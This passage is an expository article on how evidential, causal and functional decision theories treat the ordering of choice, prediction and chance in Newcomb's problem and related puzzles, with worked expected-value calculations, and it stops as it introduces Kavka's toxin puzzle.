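# How decision theories order the choice, the prediction and chance in Newcomb-style problems

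## Newcomb's problem and three kinds of order

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. An agent stands in front of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever money is inside. Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and wants as much money as possible, but does not know the forecast.

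| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented the puzzle in 1960. Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, published the first discussion of it in 1969, and Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit that essay with introducing it to philosophers. Nozick later reviewed letters from *Scientific American* readers in Martin Gardner's March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 writers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed ways to cheat or thought the set-up impossible. Philosophers more often favour taking both. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009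 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. By 2020 the shares had risen to 39.0% and 31.2%.

Much of the disagreement concerns order. The prediction happens before the act but is about the act, so in some sense it seems to depend on something that has not happened yet. People who agree on every fact about the boxes can still disagree about whether the prediction or the act comes first in the sense that matters for choosing.

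### What comes before what

Temporal order is the order in which events happen, and Newcomb's problem makes it clear. In the version described in Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), a participant first sits in an examination room while the predictor takes measurements. The predictor then makes the prediction and fills the boxes, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. Next, the participant enters a second room, with pencil, paper and ample time to think, and finally takes one box or two. The thinking time has to come after the boxes are filled because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction in an ordinary way. Neal does let participants think about the puzzle beforehand, as long as they remain free to reconsider. The decision, meaning the mental event of settling on an act, can therefore come before the prediction, but the act itself, physically taking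 one box or two, always comes after it.

In causal order, X comes before Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Changing the act would not change the prediction, which lies in the past. Secretly changing the prediction would not change the act either, because the agent cannot see the prediction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, therefore draws no arrow between the two in either direction. The prediction comes before the act in time, but neither comes before the other causally. They match because they have a common cause, some feature of the agent that the predictor could detect during the examination and that later shapes the act.

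In logical order, X comes before Y if the value of Y follows from the value of X, whatever the clock says. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Each displays 7336. Neither display causes the other, and it does not matter which calculator finished first, since both depend on the sum. In Newcomb's problem the agent's decision rule, the function from what the agent observes to what the agent does, stands where the sum stands. A competent predictor works out what the rule yields, and the agent later does what the rule yields. The rule thus comes before the prediction in logical order even though the agent applies it only afterwards. (Whether such a function is a sound thing to build a theory of choice on is a contested question of its own.)

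### Conditioning and intervention

Decision theorists make these differences precise with causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes, and multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete course of events. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to the act and the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from the contents and the act to the payoff.

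On such a graph, one can suppose that the agent takes one box either by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning treats the act as evidence, which changes beliefs about everything correlated with it, including its causes. It becomes more likely that the agent had a one-boxing predisposition, that the predictor noticed, and that the box is full. Intervention, written do(A=a) for an act A, treats the act as a change from outside. It deletes the arrows into A, sets A to the chosen value, and recalculates only what lies downstream, so beliefs about the causes of A don't change.

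Suppose that half of all participants take one box and that the predictor is right 90% of the time about either kind of participant. Before any news, the chance that the opaque box is full is one half. Conditioning on one-boxing raises it to 0.9, and conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.1. Intervening on the act leaves it at one half in both cases. Everitt and colleagues give the general form, with s for the hidden state of the world (here, the contents of the box), a for the act and e for the outcome:

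P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The two oldest decision theories differ only in whether an agent weighing an act should use P(s | a) or P(s) as the last factor.

### The three quantities

Under all three theories, the agent should maximise expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. The theories differ in how the agent should calculate it. Let U be the payoff, A the act, O whatever the agent has observed, and π the decision rule.

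Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act a that maximises E[U | A=a, O=o].

Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act a that maximises E[U | do(A=a), O=o].

Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the rule π that maximises E[U | do(π)].

An EDT agent conditions on the act and picks the one that would be the best news. A CDT agent intervenes on the act and picks the one with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the acts that EDT favours auspicious and those that CDT favours efficacious. An FDT agent also intervenes, but on its decision rule, and it counts everything that depends on the rule's output as an effect, including predictions.

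The third formula omits the observation O because an FDT agent treats an observation as an input to the rule and does not update on it when comparing rules. This makes no difference in the original problem, where the agent sees nothing that bears on the opaque box's contents, but it matters a great deal when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their equation slightly differently, with an intervention on what the decision procedure yields for one particular input. They say they prefer the version that ranges over whole rules, and that the choice of version does not affect any of the cases in their paper.

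The formula with do(π) needs a graph that includes the decision rule, and such graphs come from game theory. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2023) took the ordinary graph of a game and gave every variable an extra parent, which fixes how that variable responds to its other causes. For a decision, the extra parent is the decision rule; for any other variable, it is a set of probabilities. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) applied these "mechanised" graphs to Newcomb's problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They replaced the vague "predisposition" with an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. Their notation differs from that used above, with D for the act, D̃ for the rule, Obs_D for the observations and P for the prediction.

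An EDT agent conditions on the act, so its update runs backwards through this graph from the act to the rule, then forwards to the prediction and then to the money. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction because both are downstream of it.

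MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the quantities each theory uses. EDT requires only a record of what similar agents did and received when they faced the problem. CDT requires something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts to agents and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues know of no way, even in principle, to discover the logical part of the graph. This gap matters less in Newcomb's problem than elsewhere, because the agent's rule physically exists when the predictor examines the agent, so the arrow from rule to prediction can be an ordinary causal one. They find that an agent who follows a causal theory but intervenes on the rule also takes one box. The difference between FDT and CDT in this case is therefore the node on which the agent intervenes.

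### The sums, and how good the predictor must be

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the act, and let it be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. An EDT agent then calculates:

one box: R × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, and the agent takes one box. An FDT agent who believes the prediction tracks the rule with the same accuracy gets the same two figures. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the box already being full, and p is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

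| Theory | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (R = 0.9) | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| CDT (any R) | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT (R = 0.9) | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |

EDT's recommendation changes at the accuracy where its values for the two options are equal. It recommends one-boxing when 2R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and saw no further problem.

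Nozick did not think people would follow the calculation at such low accuracies. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he held that the predictor had to be almost certain to be right for the problem to be puzzling. Neal thinks he was mistaken about how people would behave, and points out that philosophers now routinely discuss predictors who are 90% reliable. A lower accuracy is also more practical, because nobody knows how to build a near-perfect predictor of human choices, whereas Neal argues that present-day statistics would suffice for a modestly good one.

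Putting R straight into the EDT formula can be a mistake, however, because R describes the predictor's accuracy across participants in general, while the formula requires the agent's own probability given everything the agent knows. Neal explicitly requires that nothing the agent knows make the two differ. He shows how easily this condition can fail with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. A different difficulty arises if an agent is already certain of two-boxing, because one-boxing then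 has probability zero and EDT cannot condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent with such extreme beliefs will do whatever it already believes it will do.

### The case for both boxes

The argument for two-boxing does not require probabilities. The opaque box either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of the $1,000,000 from taking only the opaque box. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each case, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing.

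Schwarz's lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrate this with an imagined friend who helped fill the boxes, knows what is inside, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since you know what her advice will be, you can follow it without looking at the signal, and it is hard to see why you should do anything else merely because you have no such friend.

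Dominance arguments fail in some settings. In Schwarz's example, a student reasons that whether she passes or fails the exam, she will have had more fun if she does not study. Suppose her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, and that she values the four outcomes at 1 (study and pass), −8 (study and fail), 5 (skip studying and pass) and −2 (skip studying and fail). Studying then has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Her argument fails because passing depends on studying, and acts can be compared state by state only if the possible states of the world are independent of the acts.

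Schwarz distinguishes three senses in which states can be independent of acts. They are logically independent if every combination of act and state is possible, probabilistically independent if learning the act would not change one's confidence in the state, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the state. "The box is full" is causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, and requiring causal independence leads to CDT. Nozick noticed that dominance disappears if the table is redrawn with "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 if it is right and $0 if it is wrong, so neither act is better in both states.

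Nozick had once considered limiting dominance arguments to states that are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Gardner's column he explains why he gave the idea up. His example is a man who knows that his father is either S, who died young of a painful hereditary disease, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also makes people more likely to be scholarly. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to playing professional baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career affects what he should believe about his father, but not who his father is. If that is why the reasoning fails, anyone who rejects the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem has to explain how the predictor differs from the gene.

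Plain EDT offers no such explanation, because it treats the two correlations alike, but FDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a close relative of Nozick's case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. They argue that a predictor reasons about what the agent will do and a lesion does not. In support, they point out that a CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to take one box that takes effect before the prediction, because it raises the chance of getting a million. The same agent will refuse a binding advance commitment never to smoke, because it does nothing to prevent cancer. So even by causal standards, the agent could usefully change something that influences the prediction, but nothing comparable that influences the lesion.

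How much that helps depends on the predictor's method as well as its accuracy, as Sjölander's model shows. He asks which decision theory a policy-maker should spread through a population, for example by teaching it. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "two boxes" prediction would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. If agents have accurate beliefs and the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to take one box, the CDT population does better when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. If the prediction tracks what the theory recommends with accuracy R, then Δ equals 2R − 1, and EDT again comes out ahead when R > 0.5005. But a predictor might instead go by age, sex and education, which teaching decision theory would not change. Δ is then zero however accurate the predictor has been, and the CDT population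 does better. An FDT agent facing this predictor would presumably take both boxes too, since only the act, and not the prediction, would depend on the agent's rule.

One-boxers also reply that they end up richer. Two-boxers answer that those who left with $1,000 never had a million available to take. Schwarz compares a game with two buttons, "dark" and "blonde". Players who press the button matching their hair get a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark-haired. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but this gives a dark-haired player no reason to press it. The comparison works only if players have no more control over their decision rule than over their hair colour, which defenders of FDT deny.

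### Where chance comes in

So far the agent has been uncertain only about the prediction. Many variants add a random input, a chance event such as a coin toss that affects the act, the prediction or the payoffs. A random input that affects whether the prediction matches the act can enter in three places. Sjölander's equations help to distinguish these places because each variable except the payoff has its own error term, which represents all the influences that the model leaves unexplained.

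A random input before the prediction affects the agent's rule. For example, the agent might have tossed a coin to choose between two philosophy courses and been persuaded by the chosen course to take both boxes. The predictor examines the agent after the toss and can detect its result, so the toss affects the prediction and the act in the same way and does not make the predictor less accurate.

A random event between the prediction and the act can affect only the act. If the predictor cannot foresee a fair coin toss, an agent who obeys the coin will match any forecast half the time. Nozick stipulated that a predictor who expects a random choice leaves the opaque box empty. Other authors have proposed less severe rules. MacDermott and colleagues model a randomising agent as one who observes a source of randomness before acting, so the coin becomes part of O and the agent's rule ("one box on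 heads, both on tails") involves no chance.

The remaining place for chance is inside the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares's model of Newcomb's problem has a variable for whether the predictor is right, which takes the value "accurate" with probability 0.99 whatever the agent is like. Neal observes that a predictor may have to randomise deliberately to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

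Two problems can have the same R and still differ in where chance enters. In one, the predictor reads every agent's rule perfectly but fills the opaque box wrongly one time in ten. In the other, the predictor makes no errors, but one time in ten the agent's hand slips after the boxes are filled, and the agent makes the choice the rule forbids. The prediction matches the act with probability 0.9 in both problems. If half the agents in each have a one-boxing rule, an EDT agent who conditions on the act expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing in both. An FDT agent evaluates the rules instead, and gets those same values only when the predictor makes the errors. When the agent's hand slips, the one-boxing rule guarantees a full box and is worth $1,000,100, including an average of $100 from taking both boxes by accident. The two-boxing rule guarantees an empty box and is worth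 $900.

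## Two boxes: does the choice or the prediction come first?

Take again the case in which half of all participants take one box and the predictor's accuracy R is 0.9. If "choice" means the act itself, the four combinations of choice and prediction have these probabilities:

| | Forecast "one box" | Forecast "both boxes" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
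| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

One way to produce this table is to start from the choice and multiply P(choice) by P(prediction | choice). Half of all participants take one box, and the predictor forecasts 90% of them correctly, so the top left cell is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other way is to start from the prediction and multiply P(prediction) by P(choice | prediction). Half of all forecasts are "one box", and 90% of the people with that forecast take one box, which again gives 0.45.

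The agreement does not depend on the even split. If 80% of participants took one box, 74% of forecasts would be "one box", and about 97.3% of the people with that forecast would take one box. The probability that a participant is forecast to take one box and does so is 0.72, whether calculated from the choice (0.8 × 0.9) or from the forecast (0.74 × 0.973). Any joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order, so even an endless record of choices and forecasts would not show whether either one influenced the other.

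The two conditional probabilities still differ in meaning, and a vague statement of the predictor's accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose that 95% of participants take both boxes and the predictor simply predicts that everyone will. It is right 95% of the time overall but wrong about every one-boxer, and an EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes. According to Neal, Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that "highly accurate" might mean no more than this overall success rate, which would leave the problem without a definite solution. Neal thinks it more natural to require equal accuracy about both kinds of participant, as in the table above, because that measures the predictor's skill.

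An agent who intervenes on the choice needs to know the causal graph as well as the probabilities in the table, because at least three graphs produce exactly the same probabilities. In one, the choice influences the forecast. In another, the forecast influences the choice, for instance because hints about it leaked and swayed participants without their noticing. In a third, some feature of the participant influences both, as in the usual telling of Newcomb's problem.

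| Causal graph | Chance of a full box after do(one box) | Chance of a full box after do(both boxes) | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice → prediction | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Prediction → choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Common cause of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent calculates expected values from the joint table, so it gets $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, whichever graph applies. A CDT agent gets the same values only in the first row. In the other rows, it values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

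### The games of Fearful and Realist

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) traces the whole dispute to the two factorisations. Benford, a physicist, had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful and Realist both describe the situation as a game between the agent and the predictor, in which each player moves by setting a probability distribution. They disagree about which distribution each player can set.

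Fearful uses the first factorisation. The predictor sets P(prediction | choice), which takes two numbers, one for each possible choice. The agent sets P(choice), which takes only one number: the probability q of taking one box. Wolpert and Benford start with a perfect predictor, but the reasoning is the same at R = 0.9. The agent's expected payoff is then

q × $900,000 + (1 − q) × $101,000

and the agent does best by setting q to 1.

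Realist uses the second factorisation. The predictor has already made the forecast, so the predictor sets P(prediction), which takes one number: the probability p of forecasting "one box". The agent then sets P(choice | prediction). Since the agent cannot see the forecast and has free will, Realist assumes that the agent can pick any q and that it will be the same after either forecast. The expected payoff is now

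p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

and the agent does best by setting q to 0, whatever p is.

Each of them maximises expected utility correctly within the game as they understand it. Wolpert and Benford therefore reject Nozick's view that the dominance principle conflicts with maximising expected utility in Newcomb's problem. They argue that the two principles seem to conflict only because people switch games halfway through the argument.

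It would be natural to object that the real problem has both features, a skilled predictor and a free agent. Wolpert and Benford have a short proof that it cannot, if "free" means what Realist takes it to mean. Suppose the predictor has accuracy R about both kinds of choice. The four cells of the table are then:

- forecast "one box", takes one box: R × q
- forecast "one box", takes both: (1 − R) × (1 − q)
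- forecast "both boxes", takes one box: (1 − R) × q
- forecast "both boxes", takes both: R × (1 − q)

Realist assumes that the choice is independent of the forecast, so the odds of taking one box rather than both must be the same after either forecast:

Rq / [(1 − R)(1 − q)] = (1 − R)q / [R(1 − q)]

If q is neither 0 nor 1, it cancels, leaving R² = (1 − R)², which holds only when R = ½. In the running example, the odds of one-boxing are 9 to 1 after the forecast "one box" and 1 to 9 after the forecast "both boxes", so they are far from equal. The proof works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the assumption that the predictor is perfect a red herring.

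The one exception is an agent who is certain to make a particular choice. That agent makes the same choice after either forecast, so independence holds trivially. Realist's argument still fails, because the agent's choice would then fix p, which Realist assumed the agent could not affect. If R is 0.9, p must be 0.9 when the agent is certain to take one box and 0.1 when the agent is certain to take both. Wolpert and Benford add that an agent limited to these two certain choices does better with one box, which is Fearful's answer.

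Conversely, an agent with Realist's kind of freedom could ruin the predictor's accuracy at will, even though that accuracy is given in the description of the problem. For example, if p is one half and the agent takes both boxes with probability three quarters whatever the forecast, the forecast matches the choice only half the time.

A longer version of the paper, also called *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), checks whether any hybrid game is an exception to the proof. If the agent has Fearful's powers and the predictor has Realist's, the result is Realist's game. If the agent has Realist's powers and the predictor has Fearful's, or if both players have both sets of powers, some pairs of moves violate the laws of probability. Wolpert and Benford call such games "over-played".

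Wolpert and Benford also consider an agent who can first pick which of the two games to play. With a perfect predictor in Fearful's game, the agent should pick Realist's game and take both boxes only if p is above 0.999. With the figures used here, Fearful's game is worth $900,000 and Realist's $501,000, so the agent should pick Fearful's. But the agent doesn't have this option in Newcomb's story. They conclude that the question is not properly posed until someone specifies which game the agent is playing. After that, it has one correct answer, and finding it requires no theory of causation or free will.

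### Filling the box after the choice

Wolpert and Benford's equations contain no time variable. They infer that the paradox and its solution would stay the same if the predictor made the "prediction" after the choice, perhaps with data collected later or even by watching the agent choose. In this version, Fearful worries that the predictor can observe the choice with high accuracy, while Realist believes the agent can hide the choice completely, so the predictor can only guess. Wolpert and Benford think the reversal makes the clash between the two assumptions much starker, but they decline to use it as an argument for either side.

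The joint probabilities of the choice and the prediction are the same whichever comes first, but the order can change the recommendation of one of the three decision theories, CDT. Suppose someone watches the agent choose, misreads the choice one time in ten, and only then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, before the agent opens it. The choice now causally influences the contents, so a CDT agent expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. The agent therefore takes one box, which few people would find paradoxical.

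Temporal order alone does not produce the change either. Suppose instead that an assistant fills the box after the choice, without knowing what was chosen, and has only the notes from the earlier examination. The contents are then settled after the choice but still do not causally depend on it.

| Who fills the opaque box (accuracy 0.9 in each case) | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor, before the choice, using the examination | One box | Both boxes | One box |
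| An observer, after the choice, having watched it | One box | One box | One box |
| An assistant, after the choice, using only the examination notes | One box | Both boxes | One box |

The FDT column assumes that the examination tracks the agent's decision rule. Wolpert and Benford's equations contain only the joint distribution and a list of who sets what, so they can't distinguish the first two rows, but a causal graph can. Wolpert and Benford note in a footnote that the choice influences the prediction in Fearful's network, and that an ordinary game with this structure would need the predictor to move second. Newcomb's rules require the predictor to move first.

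### A skilled predictor whom the choice does not influence

Neal replies to Wolpert and Benford, denying that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified. In Realist's game the prediction and the choice are probabilistically independent, which removes the problem's defining feature, a predictor with some skill. The proof that the two games are incompatible therefore doesn't threaten two-boxers, because they don't need Realist's game and can accept the table with 0.45 and 0.05 in it. A prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally, and only causal dependence matters in CDT.

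Neal supports this with a passage from David Lewis, whose article *Causal decision theory* (1981) contains one of the standard versions of CDT. Lewis builds the theory on what he calls dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the agent's present acts. The agent does not know which one is true and spreads credence (degree of belief, written C) over them. With K for a dependency hypothesis and A for an act, the expected utility is

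EU(A) = Σ C(K) · U(K and A)

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem: "the opaque box is full whatever I do" and "the opaque box is empty whatever I do". In the running example the agent gives each a credence of one half. Taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000, and taking both is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

Lewis insists on using the unconditional credence C(K). If C(K | A) replaced it, the formula would give EDT's values of $900,000 and $101,000. Lewis accepts that the choice is evidence about which hypothesis is true, but he calls choosing an act for the sake of that evidence an "irrational policy of managing the news".

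The formula contains no assumption about time. When an observer watches the choice and then fills the box, the relevant dependency hypotheses become "the box will match my choice", with credence 0.9, and "the box will be the opposite of my choice", with credence 0.1. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, even with unconditional credences. A CDT agent rejects Nozick's redrawn table, in which the states were "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", because these states are not dependency hypotheses in the original problem, where whether the predictor is right depends causally on what the agent does next.

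Neal's reply refutes the claim that two-boxers must deny the predictor's accuracy. Neither of Wolpert and Benford's characters closely resembles anyone in the actual dispute. An EDT agent need only believe that the choice is evidence of the prediction, not that it sets the prediction, and a CDT agent can accept that the two are correlated.

Wolpert and Benford are still right that the probabilities leave something open, as the three causal graphs show. Neal settles it with his description of the two rooms, which rules out any influence of the participant's deliberation on the boxes. (Some philosophers reply that the decision itself, unlike the act, already existed for the predictor to find.) But Neal's description is causal, which is awkward for Wolpert and Benford's claim that ordinary probability theory is enough.

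It is less clear that Neal has given one-boxers a reason to change their minds. Lewis's formula specifies how a CDT agent uses the correlation, but someone who thinks the correlation should guide the choice will ask why credences about the box should stay at one half while the agent considers an act that makes a full box 90% likely. The phrase "managing the news" presupposes that the agent has no control over the contents in any sense that matters for choosing, and one group of authors denies this.

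### What the prediction would have been

Causal decision theorists can also state their view through counterfactuals, statements about what would have been true if something else had happened. Robert Stalnaker proposed this in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Their formula uses the probability that the box would be full if the agent took one box, rather than the probability that it is full given one-boxing. Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that they count a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts if it would hold under one act exactly when it would hold under the other. Stalnaker argued that because the act does not cause the prediction, "if I took one box, the prediction would have been one box" has the same probability as the prediction itself. That probability is one half in the example,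 so one-boxing is again worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy objects to the last step. He agrees that the act does not cause the prediction but denies that the prediction would therefore have been the same if the agent had acted differently. The argument dates from a 1992 paper. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) turns it into a decision theory with its own formulas, which he calls Non-Nashian Decision Theory.

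Fourny uses Stalnaker and Lewis's possible-worlds account of counterfactuals. To judge what would have happened if the agent had taken both boxes, one looks at the closest possible world in which the agent does so. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $1,000,000. There are two candidates for the closest two-boxing world. In the first, the prediction is unchanged, so that box is still full and the agent gets $1,001,000. In the second, the prediction is still correct, so that box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A CDT agent compares the actual world with the first candidate and regrets leaving $1,000 behind. Fourny's agent compares it with the second and is glad to have gained $999,000.

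The usual story does not settle which world is closer, so Fourny concludes that Newcomb's problem is underspecified on this point. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, likewise hold that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally rational but start from different assumptions. They see Wolpert and Benford's work as a probabilistic illustration of the same idea. Fourny's calculation assumes a predictor who is always right. The obvious extension to R = 0.9 is that the prediction would have matched a different choice nine times in ten, which gives the familiar expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

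Fourny and colleagues compare two-boxing and one-boxing to two models of competition between firms. In Cournot competition, each firm treats the other's output as fixed. In Stackelberg competition, one firm leads and takes into account how the other will react. A two-boxer treats the predictor's move as fixed, as in Cournot's model. A one-boxer acts like a Stackelberg leader even though the predictor has already moved, because the predictor reacted to an anticipation of the choice. Dupuy calls it "occurring time" when an agent takes the past as given, and "projected time" when the agent treats the past as having anticipated the present choice.

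A small game shows how much this can change. Peter moves first in both standard game theory and projected time. He can stay out, in which case he and Mary both get 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. Standard game theory starts with the last move. Mary would betray Peter because 2 is more than 1, so he stays out and both get 0. In projected time, Mary reasons that if she were to betray Peter, he would have foreseen it and stayed out, and she would not have had a turn. She therefore cooperates, Peter trusts her, and each gets 1.

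Dupuy conjectured that games between such players always have exactly one solution, and that no other outcome is better for everyone. Fourny and colleagues proved this for games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. The result is hard to accept because Mary already knows that Peter has trusted her when her turn comes, whereas a participant in Newcomb's problem cannot see inside the opaque box. A causal decision theorist would tell her that she can take the 2.

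### Why this is not backward causation

Under backward causation, a later event causes an earlier one. If the choice caused the prediction, there would be an arrow from the choice to the prediction, and a CDT agent would take one box, just as it would if an observer filled the box after the choice. Nozick excluded this possibility when he set out the problem, and Neal likewise requires the predictor to be part of the physical world and unable to see the future directly. But Neal mentions a 1998 paper in which Schmidt argues that a problem with a highly accurate predictor is best understood as involving backward causation.

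In Dupuy and Fourny's account, the predictor forecasts the choice by ordinary means before the agent makes it, and nobody changes the past. They claim only that the predictor would also have been right if the agent had chosen differently. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes this as a prediction that is correct in all possible worlds. The agent is free in the sense that another choice was possible, but not in the stronger sense that they could have made it with the same past.

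Fourny points to entangled particles in quantum physics to show that counterfactual dependence can exist without causation. If the measurement on one particle had turned out differently, the measurement on the other would have too, although no signal passes between them. But experimenters cannot choose how a measurement turns out, so they cannot use the correlation to get a result they want from the other particle. The comparison therefore doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether a participant can use the correlation with the predictor in that way.

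The position is also supposed to differ from EDT, but the two papers describe the difference differently. Fourny and colleagues wrote that counterfactual dependence technically means statistical dependence, a symmetrical relation that ignores the direction of time. With only that definition, the theory would be hard to tell apart from EDT. Fourny later insisted that the probability of a counterfactual is fundamentally different from a conditional probability, and that counterfactual dependence can hold in one direction only. The later version has an advantage over plain EDT in Nozick's story of the would-be academic and the hereditary disease, because Fourny's assumption about predictors does not imply that the man would have had a different father if he had chosen differently.

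*Backtracking* is reasoning from a change in a later event to a change in its causes, and causal decision theorists refuse to do it when they evaluate acts. Lewis's reason for refusing goes beyond Newcomb's problem, because he analysed causation itself in terms of counterfactuals. Roughly, he held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If he had also accepted that the air pressure would not have fallen without the barometer falling, his analysis would have made the barometer a cause of the weather. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he says that causation runs from past to future, so the counterfactuals used to analyse it must reflect that asymmetry.

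In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis rejects what he calls a "spurious reverse dependence of cause on effect". He says that if an effect had been absent, its cause would still have occurred but failed to produce it. Applied to Newcomb's problem, this means that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the disposition that the predictor detected would still have existed but failed to produce its usual act. The prediction would have been the same, and the opaque box would still have been full.

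Causal decision theorists still favor taking both boxes even when the predictor has a perfect record. Some one-boxers say that if the predictor is certain to be right, the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, answers that an agent who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both. Dupuy and Fourny disagree because they hold that if the agent had taken both, the million would not have been in the box.

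Successful forecasts can't show which of the two views is right, because they cover only choices that people actually made. An experimenter could wait until the boxes are full and then assign choices at random, and the forecasts would presumably match the assigned choices only about half the time. A CDT agent would take this as proof that the contents do not depend on the choice. Dupuy and Fourny could reply that the predictor forecast what the participants would decide for themselves, and the random assignment prevented them from deciding.

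## The toxin puzzle: when is a decision made?

In Newcomb's problem the money depends on a forecast of what the agent will do, but in a puzzle the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, it depends on what the agent intends to do. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

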